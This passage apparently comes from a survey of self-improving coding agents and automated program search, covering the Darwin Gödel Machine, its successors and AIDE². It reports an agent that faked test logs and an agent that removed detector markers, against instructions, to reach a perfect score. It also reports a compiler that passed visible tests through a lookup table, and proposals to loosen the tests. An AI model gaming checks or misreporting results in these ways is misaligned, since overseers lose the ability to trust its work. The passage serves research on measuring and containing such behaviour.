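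Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied greatly. In the worst case, the task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search discarded it in favour of the table, which scored higher on the visible tests.

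Such tricks were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features failed to work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Some of the gaps between visible and hidden test scores probably reflect difficulty rather than reward hacking. When Zhao and colleagues let the agents see tests that combined features, the gap for one database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points, and several others barely changed.

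SpecBench also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's Claude had written under human supervision. The compiler had passed a standard suite of more than 900 valid C programs. On SpecBench, it handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones that a compiler should reject. Like the ReLU test, the standard suite left out an entire kind of input, so adding more valid programs would not have revealed the problem.

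Benchmark designers have responded by protecting their evaluators. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for another type of AI chip, hides some test cases, checks the output of each case and prevents submitted code from tampering with the timer. These measures block known tricks, but a kernel that passes the hidden cases could still fail on inputs that weren't tested.

### Checking all inputs or only some

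How predictable a found program is depends less on how the search found it than on whether its check covers all inputs or a sample. Nobody could have predicted the 48-multiplication formula or the lookup-table compiler from the code each search started with. But anyone can know what the formula will give for any two matrices, in exact arithmetic, because its check covers all of them. The compiler's visible tests established its output for only a few dozen programs.

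Testing every candidate on all inputs is often too slow. For the attention kernel, tests on random inputs filtered thousands of possible edits with little computation, and experts fully examined only the final version. When engineers cannot fully check performance, as with data-centre scheduling, they can still limit the search to choices that cannot break anything.

A C compiler has to handle an unlimited number of programs, so no list of tests can cover them all, but a proof can. Xavier Leroy's CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, has a computer-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies. Producing the proof took years of work, beginning with an exact definition of what each C program means.

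## The Darwin Gödel Machine and agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve edits programs for other tasks but not its own code. A self-improving program edits itself, so a bad edit can damage its ability to make the next one. One way to prevent this is to require a proof that each change is an improvement before making it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that works this way, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose best-known formulas refer to themselves.

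### Changing only after a proof

A Gödel machine starts with two parts, one that acts in the world and one that searches for proofs. The proof searcher has axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code and whatever is known about the environment. It also has a utility function, a formula for what the machine should maximise, such as total expected reward over its lifetime.

The proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than keeping the current code. When it finds both, the machine switches. The new program can replace any of the old software, including the proof searcher.

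"Leaving the code as it is" includes continuing the search, which might find something better. Suppose a rewrite would raise the machine's expected utility from 100 to 120, but the searcher would probably soon find another that raises it to 150, so the expected utility of waiting is 140. Since waiting is worth more than switching now, no valid proof for the first rewrite exists, and the machine keeps searching. From this, Schmidhuber proves that every switch the machine makes is better than waiting for an alternative, provided that the axioms are consistent. As with binary search, the proof applies to a real machine only if the axioms describe it correctly.

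Some of these proofs could be easy. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine is clearly worthwhile if the change takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, and the machine can prove this without calculating the exact utility of making the change or not. But Gödel's results imply that some useful changes can't be proved useful, and the machine has to ignore those.

Even if a proof exists, finding it could take far too long. The initial searcher runs all possible proof-writing programs in turn and gives shorter ones more time. If there are 10 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about 1/10²⁰ of the time. A program that could write the proof in one second when run alone would need around three trillion years. The machine could speed up its searcher, but only after finding a proof that the change was useful.

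It is hard even to write suitable axioms for an agent built on a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a tool that runs tests, which might help one agent and confuse another, depending on the model's training and the task. A proof that the tool helps would have to establish what the model will write on tasks nobody has seen yet.

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from the early 1980s, had already changed itself without proofs. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to find interesting concepts and to create and revise heuristics. Each heuristic had a worth, which rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery. One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that it had discovered nothing and was adding its own name to the credits for other heuristics' discoveries.

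### Testing instead of proving

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test on programming tasks. Researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI built it. It starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with two tools. One runs commands, and the other can view, create or overwrite whole files.

The software keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this one. Each round begins by choosing a parent from the archive at random, with chances in proportion to

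weight = 1/(1 + exp(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents that the search has not built on much. This is how the rule would treat an invented archive of three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 4 | 0.009 | 2% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 67% |
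| C | 50% | 3 | 0.125 | 31% |

Agent B is the likeliest parent although C has a higher score. Every agent short of a perfect score keeps some chance.

A separate language model then reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, and describes one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer. The parent carries out this request on a copy of its own code, and the edited copy is the child.

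The child first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest agents attempt 200 in total. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The software discards the others, about half of the children in the main experiment.

The agent can change its tools, its prompts and the order of its steps, but not the weights of the language model, the benchmark, or the outer loop that chooses parents and maintains the archive. The design assumes that an agent that is better at programming tasks will also be better at improving itself. That is plausible when both tasks consist of editing code, but there is less reason to expect that an agent that is better at writing essays, for example, will be better at improving itself. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends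 the system to other kinds of task by making the procedure that proposes changes part of the program the agent can edit.

### Scores and ablations

The main benchmark was SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can resolve real problem reports from open-source Python projects. Over 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

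The other benchmark was Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The best score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. A lower score on the full benchmark was to be expected, because the search had selected the best agent by its score on those 50 tasks.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest because newer language models start much higher. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the initial agent used an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters and scored 68.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks before any self-modification.

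To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the system made almost no progress because one bad edit made all later edits harder. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that had scored lower than their parents. Letting improved agents do the editing added about 10 points, which is evidence that earlier improvements help produce later ones.

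That last comparison is uncertain. On SWE-bench, the full system's run cost more than twice as much as the run in which the original agent made all the edits. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gap there is probably not due to chance, but there is no similar figure for SWE-bench.

### What the agents changed

Most of the changes are ones a human programmer might have made. Agents became able to view selected lines of a file and to replace one passage instead of overwriting the whole file. The replacement tool makes no change if the passage occurs more than once, and the agent that wrote the tool also wrote tests for this case. Later agents made several attempts at a task, kept a record of earlier attempts, and used a language model to choose the best result.

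Changes like these can also help other language models. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent using the same model. With o3-mini, the best agent solved 33.0% and the original solved 23.0%. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, double the original agent's score.

Transfer from the Polyglot run was much weaker. Its best agent raised the Polyglot scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by just over one percentage point each, or about three of the 225 tasks. On SWE-bench, it scored 24.5%, up from 20.0%.

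### A perfect score with the problem unsolved

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as text without using the tool. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a case in which the model made up a log showing that tests had passed, when no tests had run. The log then became part of the model's input, and the model continued as if its changes had passed the tests.

The researchers tried using the system to fix this by running a separate search that scored agents on how well they avoided made-up tool use. The score relied on special markers that the software attached to real tool calls. A marker in the model's ordinary text meant that the model was imitating a call.

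One agent soon reached the maximum score of 2.0 by removing the markers the detector relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The detector could then no longer detect made-up results. Another agent scored 1.67 through changes that did reduce made-up results.

The researchers noticed the gaming because the archive records every change to the code, and they read the change that had produced the perfect score. They had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and this kind of gaming was more common in runs where they had not.

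### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent that solves many tasks may still produce weak descendants, for example because its code is tangled and hard to improve. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which appeared in October 2025, therefore evaluates a potential parent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants.

Suppose agent A solved 6 of its 10 tasks, but its descendants solved only 8 of 30. Agent B solved 5 of 10, and its descendants solved 22 of 30. A's own score is higher, but A's clade solved 14 of 40 tasks and B's solved 27 of 40, so the Huxley version will usually build on B.

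It chooses agents by Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance trying promising options with learning about uncertain ones. For each agent, the software draws a random success rate from a range that fits the clade's results, then picks the agent with the highest draw. The range is wide when there are few results, so a new agent still has a chance of being picked. The software also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing weak ones early.

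Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, list Polyglot scores for both versions with the same small coding model. The starting agent solved 20.0% of the 225 tasks, the Darwin version's best agent solved 27.1%, and the Huxley version's best agent solved 30.5%. They also point out that the Huxley version tests different agents on different random tasks, so an agent can look strong because it happened to get easy ones.

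### Learning from comparisons

In the Darwin and Huxley versions, each edit responds to a single failed attempt at a task, although the archive holds many other attempts. The Mendel Gödel Machine also uses two kinds of comparison. It can show an agent two of the agent's own attempts at different tasks, to look for a weakness that affects both. It can also show the agent how an agent from another branch of the family tree handled the same task.

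A simple example shows why this could help. Suppose a task uses five parts of an agent and one is faulty. After one failure, an editor that picks a part at random has a one-in-five chance of finding the fault. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only two of those parts with the first, the chance rises to one in two. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this argument, but their proof assumes that the comparison is sound. Comparing two failures with different causes would mislead the editor.

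The Huxley and Mendel versions had the same budget of 200 task attempts and 24 edits. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley version rose from 68.3% to 73.3% and the Mendel version rose to 78.3%, which is three more tasks solved. On Polyglot, scores rose from 50.8% to 77.9% for the Huxley version and 93.2% for the Mendel version. The Mendel version's best Polyglot agent also improved on two other benchmarks, by 10 and 13 points, while the Huxley version's best agent hardly changed overall.

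It is less clear that the comparisons caused the improvement. With only one kind of comparison switched on, the Mendel version scored 74.6% or 79.7% on Polyglot, depending on which, about the same as the Huxley version with neither. The two kinds may work much better together, or the full system may have had a lucky run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs.

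### Spending less on tests

Testing is the main expense in these searches. Fu and colleagues estimate that in their set-up, one self-edit costs $0.12 and a test on 50 Polyglot tasks costs $6.00. Their system, SIFT, uses a language model to compare the complete code of two agents and pick the better one. Each new agent goes through up to ten comparisons, which cost about $0.44 in total.

The software combines the verdicts with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every agent a strength θ (theta) such that

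probability that agent i beats agent j = θᵢ/(θᵢ + θⱼ)

If one agent has three times the strength of another, the judge should pick it 75% of the time. SIFT chooses parents using both this ranking and the test scores. It can build on a promising agent while the tests are still running.

SIFT reached 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark with o3-mini solving the tasks and GPT-5.4 as the judge. Three repeats scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. The Darwin version had reached 30.7% with many more agents. The comparison isn't exact, because the model that made the Darwin version's edits was no longer available and SIFT had help from a judge much stronger than o3-mini. Without the judge, SIFT scored 29.8%.

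On TerminalBench, a set of tasks carried out by typing commands, the judge was more reliable than the test scores. The starting agent solved 14 of the 50 tasks used in the search, the highest-scoring agent solved 19 and the judge's favourite solved 18. Fu and colleagues then ran each of them three times on all 89 tasks. The starting agent averaged 26.0, the highest-scoring agent 25.0 and the judge's favourite 32.7. The search's apparent best agent was therefore no better than the one it had started from. (This was a single search, so the judge may do less well in others.)

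### Replacing the test as agents improve

A fixed test stops being useful once agents pass nearly all of it, because it no longer separates better agents from worse ones. It also can't guide the search on tasks such as writing a scientific paper, where no program can check the result. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, by Alex Iacob and others, addresses both problems by improving the evaluator along with the agents.

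The evaluator can itself be an agent, such as one that reviews papers. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), it stays fixed within each phase of the search so that scores from the same phase are comparable. A new evaluator can replace it between phases. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* explains that the new evaluator must first beat the old one on trusted examples with known correct judgements. The software then deletes the old evaluator's scores because they aren't comparable with the new one's.

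Papers written by agents from this search were accepted 1.78 to 1.86 times as often as papers by agents from earlier methods, but the reviewers were also AI agents. Agents that grade mathematical proofs became 9% more accurate, which is stronger evidence because their accuracy was measured against known grades. People still have to supply the trusted examples that test the evaluators. If nobody adds harder ones, evaluators will eventually reach the same kind of ceiling that agents did.

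### ELITE and improvement without task scores

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, removed task scores from the loop in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. They released their system, ELITE, in November 2026.

In each of ten rounds, a language model reads the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements. The agent implements each one separately, starting from the same version. Ordinary scripts then discard any result that does not compile, lacks a required function or changes files it shouldn't. The model reads the remaining versions and writes a new agent that combines the changes it judges compatible. This agent must pass a stricter check, including short trial runs of its tools and main routine. If the new agent fails, the old one stays in use.

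In one round, two versions had improved the tool that runs commands. One reported whether a command had failed but timed out on very long output, while the other could read long output but didn't report failures. A tool combining both changes returned all 100,000 lines of a test output along with the correct failure code.

Every system in the comparison below used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and started from the same agent. SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark of the same kind as SWE-bench, and SWE-bench Verified is a version of SWE-bench whose tasks people have checked. Each figure after the first row is an average of three runs.

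| System | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin version | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley version | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE without validity checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

On SWE-bench Pro, the three systems differ by less than two tasks out of 60. But the Darwin and Huxley versions had used those 60 tasks to guide their searches, so their scores in this column are validation scores. On the other two benchmarks, which none of the systems had used, ELITE gained 9 and 5 points, while neither of the other two gained more than about a point. Most of the Darwin and Huxley versions' improvement seems to have been specific to the tasks they were selected on.

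A variant of ELITE supports this explanation. It tested the seven versions on 30 of the Pro tasks in each round and kept the highest scorer instead of combining changes. It reached 91.7% on Pro, the highest score of any variant, but only 62.0% on Polyglot, below the starting agent. (This was one run.)

ELITE also took less time and money. A search lasted 4.9 hours on average and cost about $8, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the Darwin version and 16 hours and $30 for the Huxley version.

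Removing the validity checks left the Pro score about where it had started and made the agent considerably worse on the other benchmarks. The checks test only whether an agent still works, not how well it solves tasks, but without them a broken agent can become the ancestor of all later versions. The checks also sometimes reject working agents. In one run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, the first check rejected seven of 48 versions, six of them wrongly.

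The checks can't guarantee progress either. In the same run, ELITE accepted five new agents over ten rounds. The score was 81.7% after the first and 86.7% after the last, but it fell twice in between. The researchers measured these scores only afterwards, so nobody running the search would have known about the drops.

### What a proof would have guaranteed

Nobody could predict which rewrite a Gödel machine would find, but any rewrite it made would be a proven improvement by its own utility function. A benchmark score supports a much weaker claim. For one agent chosen in advance and tested on 60 tasks, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. The score also doesn't measure how the agent's descendants will perform, whereas a Gödel machine's proof must cover every later change the rewrite would lead to.

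Requiring a proof, however, would not have stopped the agent from getting a perfect score by removing the markers. If a Gödel machine's utility function had been that score, removing the markers would have raised its utility, and the machine could have proved it. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats such a proof as relative to the utility specification, which must be supplied separately. Hoare's concession about errors in the specification applies here too.

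People found the problem because the agent made its changes in ordinary code. Training a neural network also leaves a record, but that record consists of millions of small changes to numbers. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive shows which agent introduced each change, so people can review the change and go back to an earlier agent.

Readable code also lets people set limits before a search begins. In some of SIFT's runs, the model that diagnosed failures proposed giving agents more time or more retries on the test, which would have raised scores without improving the agents. Fu and colleagues blocked these proposals by rejecting any change to the test's files.

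Reading an agent's code can reveal faults that its score doesn't show, and a language model can do some of that reading. SIFT's judge ranked the highest-scoring TerminalBench agent below its top choice partly because the agent's main new feature, a step for checking its own answers, was off by default. The judge also found that a tool described as keeping its state between commands started afresh each time. In ELITE, one proposed editing tool looked for the closest match when it couldn't find the exact text. When told to replace the setting "timeout_s", which wasn't in the file, it replaced "timeout_ms". The combined version allowed only differences in spaces at the ends of lines.

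These faults are in the scaffold, and a reader can work out what each line of its code does. The language model's response to the scaffold is much harder to predict. Zhang and colleagues found that different implementations of the same feature, a tool for making smaller edits to files, could lead to very different scores, and they had to run the agents to find out which implementation worked best.

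## AIDE², a research agent improved over eight unattended days

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents fix bugs and solve programming exercises. AIDE², from the company Weco AI, applies a similar loop to agents that do machine-learning research, such as finding a better way to train a model. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day run without human intervention. On four outside benchmarks, the resulting agent did at least as well as one that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

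The AIDE² paper uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean a loop in which each accepted change becomes the starting point for the next. Other researchers reserve the term for a system that also gets better at making improvements. The evidence that AIDE² meets this stricter definition is much weaker than the evidence that it meets the first.

### An agent that edits an agent

The inner agent starts with a program and a score to raise. It edits the program, runs it, reads the score and repeats until its budget runs out, then submits the version it judges best. Its tasks include training models, writing programs for contest-style optimisation problems, and improving the scaffolds of other agents. The outer agent works the same way, but it edits the inner agent's code.

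Each task has a public score, which guides the inner agent's search, and a private score on held-out data that the inner agent never sees. The grade of an agent a is its average private score:

g(a) = (1/T) × Σ rₜ(xₜ)

Here T is the number of tasks, xₜ is the solution that the agent submits for task t, and rₜ is the private score for that task. Suppose there are three tasks and the current agent scores 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, for a grade of 0.70. A rewrite that scores 0.66, 0.71 and 0.76 has a grade of 0.71, so it replaces the current agent even though it does worse on the third task. (In practice, each agent attempts each task several times, and the software averages the results.)

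The private data affected which rewrites survived. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the current agent on the public scores.

For each task, every agent had the same dollar budget to cover both its use of the language model and the cost of running its solutions, so none could raise its grade simply by spending more on a longer search. The outer agent tried several rewrites that took a majority vote among solutions, but none was kept. It noted that the extra calls to the language model used up money that could have paid for more search.

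The inner agents used Gemini 3 Flash and the outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7. These models also stayed fixed, and only the inner agent's scaffold changed.

### Seven rewrites out of 99

The starting agent, a simplified version of Weco's earlier research agent AIDE, had a grade of 0.703. Over eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. The loop accepted seven, which raised the grade to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, got 0.749 on the same tasks. In two further runs, the loop accepted two and four rewrites.

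Seven acceptances are weaker evidence of progress than they may seem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate what would happen if no proposal were any better than the starting agent and the grades differed only by luck. The first proposal would have a one-in-two chance of getting the best grade so far, the second a one-in-three chance, and so on. The expected number of acceptances from 99 proposals is therefore

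1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

Under these assumptions, about one run in nine would accept seven or more. Chen and colleagues treat the figure as a reference point, not a limit, because real grades don't fit the assumptions exactly. For example, every agent attempts the same tasks, so the errors in their grades are correlated. The final grade is also the best of many noisy ones, so it is probably a little too high, like the winning validation score in an AutoML search.

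The outside benchmarks are better evidence because they played no part in choosing the rewrites. ALE-Bench uses optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench uses machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench uses research projects with existing code. In the WeatherBench 2 task, which was unlike any of the selection tasks, the agents had to improve the core of a physics-based weather model. The figure after each ± is the standard error, a typical size for the chance error in an average.

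| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| After step 47 (fifth accepted rewrite) | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| After step 85 (seventh accepted rewrite) | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Weco's production agent | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6% ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

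The final agent beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, and on the first three the margins were too large to attribute to chance. It clearly beat the production agent only on ALE-Bench, where the production agent did no better than the starting agent. The final and production agents nearly tied on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. The last two rewrites helped on ALE-Bench but made no clear difference elsewhere.

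The weather result is the most interesting for predictability, although it comes from one task with three runs per agent. On every run, both improved agents found the same family of changes to the model's numerical methods, with almost identical gains. The other two agents found something comparable on at most one run each. So on this task, the rewrites made the agent's results more consistent as well as better.

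The new scaffold also helped other language models. With $20 per run on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash in the final scaffold scored 1,858, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 in the starting scaffold scored 1,796. On MLE-Bench, however, Fable 5 did about equally well in either scaffold.

### What the rewrites changed

The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly all its work could descend from one early draft. The final agent gives each solution one of five strategy labels, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite", and divides its steps among them. It usually picks a strategy with UCB1, a standard rule which in its usual form chooses the highest value of

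average score + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where n is the number of steps so far and nᵢ is the number spent on that strategy. Suppose that 15 of the first 20 steps went to a strategy averaging 0.70 and five to one averaging 0.60. Their values are 0.70 + 0.63 = 1.33 and 0.60 + 1.09 = 1.69, so the next step goes to the second strategy, which has the lower average but has had fewer tries. Bayesian optimisation also gives credit for uncertainty in this way. Every five steps, the agent takes its best solution so far and develops it under a different strategy, in case the current one has stopped making progress.

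The agent's memory also changed. The starting agent put its whole history into each prompt for new or improved code, and five of its FML-Bench runs ended early because the prompt became too long for the language model. The final agent includes a short summary instead. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench and seven times shorter on MLE-Bench. Since providers charge for language models by the token, the savings paid for more steps. If at least 15% of recent attempts crash, the agent also adds up to three of the most common error messages to the prompt.

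The rewrites added several safeguards. One reminds the language model, whenever it writes code, that the score will be based on hidden data. Another repeats the request if the model returns almost no code.

A third was supposed to stop the agent from submitting a solution that had scored well by luck. It lowers each candidate's score according to its distance from the median of the top candidates. Suppose the top scores are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 and the penalty is half the distance from the median. The adjusted scores are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.65, so the same candidate wins. The rule's penalty always preserves the order of the candidates. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the outside benchmarks and found that it had never changed a choice.

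The final agent also included a repair to a faulty scoring script. On one task, a single failed test case made the script crash on all the others, and the agent's patch let the remaining cases count. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent fixed the broken test instead of exploiting it. The patch may have raised the agent's grade on that task without improving its research, although this can't explain the gains on outside benchmarks. The Darwin agent that removed the markers from its tool calls had also changed what its scorer could measure, and someone had to read both changes to tell which was a repair and which was cheating.

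Reading the code has not explained the agent as a whole. Srikanth and colleagues describe the improved agents as complex and hard to interpret. They don't know which parts produce the gains and which are leftovers from earlier rewrites.

### Less reward hacking

The researchers measured reward hacking on KernelBench, which had not been used in the run. As in the group's earlier study, they compared each kernel's speed in isolation with its speed in training, this time for three kinds of neural network. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but, in training, either crashed or kept less than half of that speed-up.

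The reward-hacking rate was 55% for the starting agent (21 of 38 cases), 39% after step 47 (15 cases) and 32% at the end (12 cases), compared with 39% for the production agent (15 cases). The sample was small and, as before, a kernel could count as reward hacking without any deliberate trick.

The grade didn't measure this behaviour, and Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites reduced it. But the reduction makes sense, because the private scores favoured agents whose solutions performed well on unseen data, and the reminder about hidden data may have discouraged solutions that only suited the visible test.

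### Is the improved agent a better improver?

Weco's production agent made all the rewrites in the eight-day run. The run therefore shows that a fixed agent can keep improving another one, but not whether the improved agent would be any better at making such improvements.

Srikanth and colleagues tested this with what they call an ignition test. They ran the outer loop six more times for 50 steps each, always starting from the inner agent that had emerged at step 47. That agent also served as the outer agent in three runs, and the production agent did in the other three. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The runs with the improved outer agent came close to their final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, which might mean it needs fewer attempts. The researchers consider the test inconclusive because results varied widely and they had only three runs with each outer agent,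 as more would have cost too much.

Claims that AI progress will accelerate by itself depend on this question. Suppose the first round of improvement adds 10 points, and each later round adds a fixed multiple of what the previous round added. If the multiple is 0.8, the total will never exceed 50 points. If it is 1.2, the tenth round alone adds about 52. The multiple depends on how much better the system gets at finding improvements and how much harder the remaining improvements are to find. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models both effects, along with the delay before a more capable system speeds up later research.

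A rising score can't show which effect is stronger. Chen and colleagues give an example in which every improver, good or bad, adds 0.1 to system A and 0.8 to system B. If an early improver works on A and a later one on B, the later one looks eight times as good. To compare improvers fairly, researchers have to give them the same starting system and budget, as in the ignition test.

This kind of comparison is rare. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies of self-improving systems. Of these, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver, but only four compared an earlier improver with a later one from the same start at a matched budget. The Darwin Gödel Machine's experiment, in which the original agent made all the edits, does not qualify because that run and the one whose editor could change soon had different agents to improve. The experiment measured the benefit of letting the editor change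 over a whole run.

### The dispute over compounding gains

Srikanth and colleagues see sustained self-improvement as a possible answer to the long-standing problem that each advance in research tends to require more resources than the last. They argue that their loop already moves part of the work from expert engineers to computers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a September survey by Hao Wu, Qingsong Wen and others, accepts that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but concludes that existing studies do not yet establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". The computer scientist Peter Bentley was also sceptical in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (October 2026), but of other experiments, such as A-Evolve-Training, not of AIDE².

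The AIDE² results fit the survey's conclusion. They are good evidence that the loop can produce a better research agent, but the only direct test of a better improver found no difference in the final grades.

AI companies provide another kind of evidence, because they use their own models to build the next ones. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses a report that Anthropic commissioned, in which METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code. It considered these estimates substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful.

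If the estimate is right, AI is already speeding up AI research considerably. Compounding would require more than one such doubling, and a tool could double researchers' speed once without making them any faster after that. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that no AI system can yet design and develop its successor by itself, and that such a system is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that there is not even a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes.

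### Steering the search with stated values

A score determines which changes are kept, but the agent decides which changes to try. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) tested whether a short statement of values affects those decisions. An agent using Claude Opus 5 improved a program over 15 sessions of up to half an hour each. Its instructions included about 135 words on what to value. The "openness" version told it to prefer bold transformations to safe adjustments, and the "conservation" version told it to take small, well-tested steps. Other agents received either no values statement or a placebo text about things like birdsong and the smell of rain. The researchers ran each version ten times on each of six tasks.

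The clearest difference was on an ALE-Bench problem about drawing a fishing net around as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible:

| Instructions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 |
| No values | 550,220 |
| Placebo | 549,616 |
| Conservation | 511,544 |

All ten openness runs beat all ten conservation runs. Every conservation program kept a search based on columns, while every openness program switched to one of two other methods. Across the six tasks, openness runs produced longer and more complex code on average than runs with no values, and conservation runs produced shorter code.

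So someone who knew an agent's instructions could have predicted roughly how bold its changes would be and how long its code would get, but the effect on the score would have been harder to predict. Openness had no advantage over conservation in the sliding-tile game 2048, and its advantage on the fishing problem disappeared when the researchers used the cheaper model Claude Haiku. Rewording the openness statement as rules meant to give the same advice also lowered its scores significantly.

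The instructions mattered more when the agent had more freedom. In the game 2048, the differences between versions shrank by more than half when the agent could only tune a fixed game-playing engine instead of writing its own. The differences also shrank when agents could revise their values. On the fishing problem, the spread of scores fell to about a third of its original size, as the openness agents got worse and the conservation agents got better. Designers who want a lasting influence on what an agent builds may therefore have to stop it from editing the instructions they give it.

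### A model that edits its own weights

AIDE² changed only the code around a language model. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a model changed its own weights without gradient descent or any other training. The model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, received its graded answers to practice mathematics problems. It could write code to read and change its weights, and could run itself up to 20 times per session to test the effects. The software then tested each proposed edit on practice problems that the model could not otherwise use, and the model decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit.

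In the first eight of these sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 new problems by adding 0.5 to the "time-step bias" in every linear-attention layer. These layers keep a running summary of the text so far, and a higher bias makes them discard earlier text faster. The unedited model often repeated itself until it reached its length limit without giving an answer. In one case it wrote the same sentence 549 times. After the edit, fewer answers reached the limit.

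Every session started from the original weights, so these gains did not build on one another over the eight rounds, and the 63.8% came from a single edit. Smaller models in the same family did worse with the same tools. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, the 4-billion model withdrew its edits after they ruined its answers, and the 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

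Fan and colleagues point out that people can read and undo such an edit, as they can a change to code. This one is simpler than most of AIDE²'s rewrites, since subtracting 0.5 from the same numbers reverses it. The weight changes from ordinary training are much harder to describe. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write its own training examples and instructions for using them. People can read those too, but the resulting weight changes are as hard to follow as in any other training.

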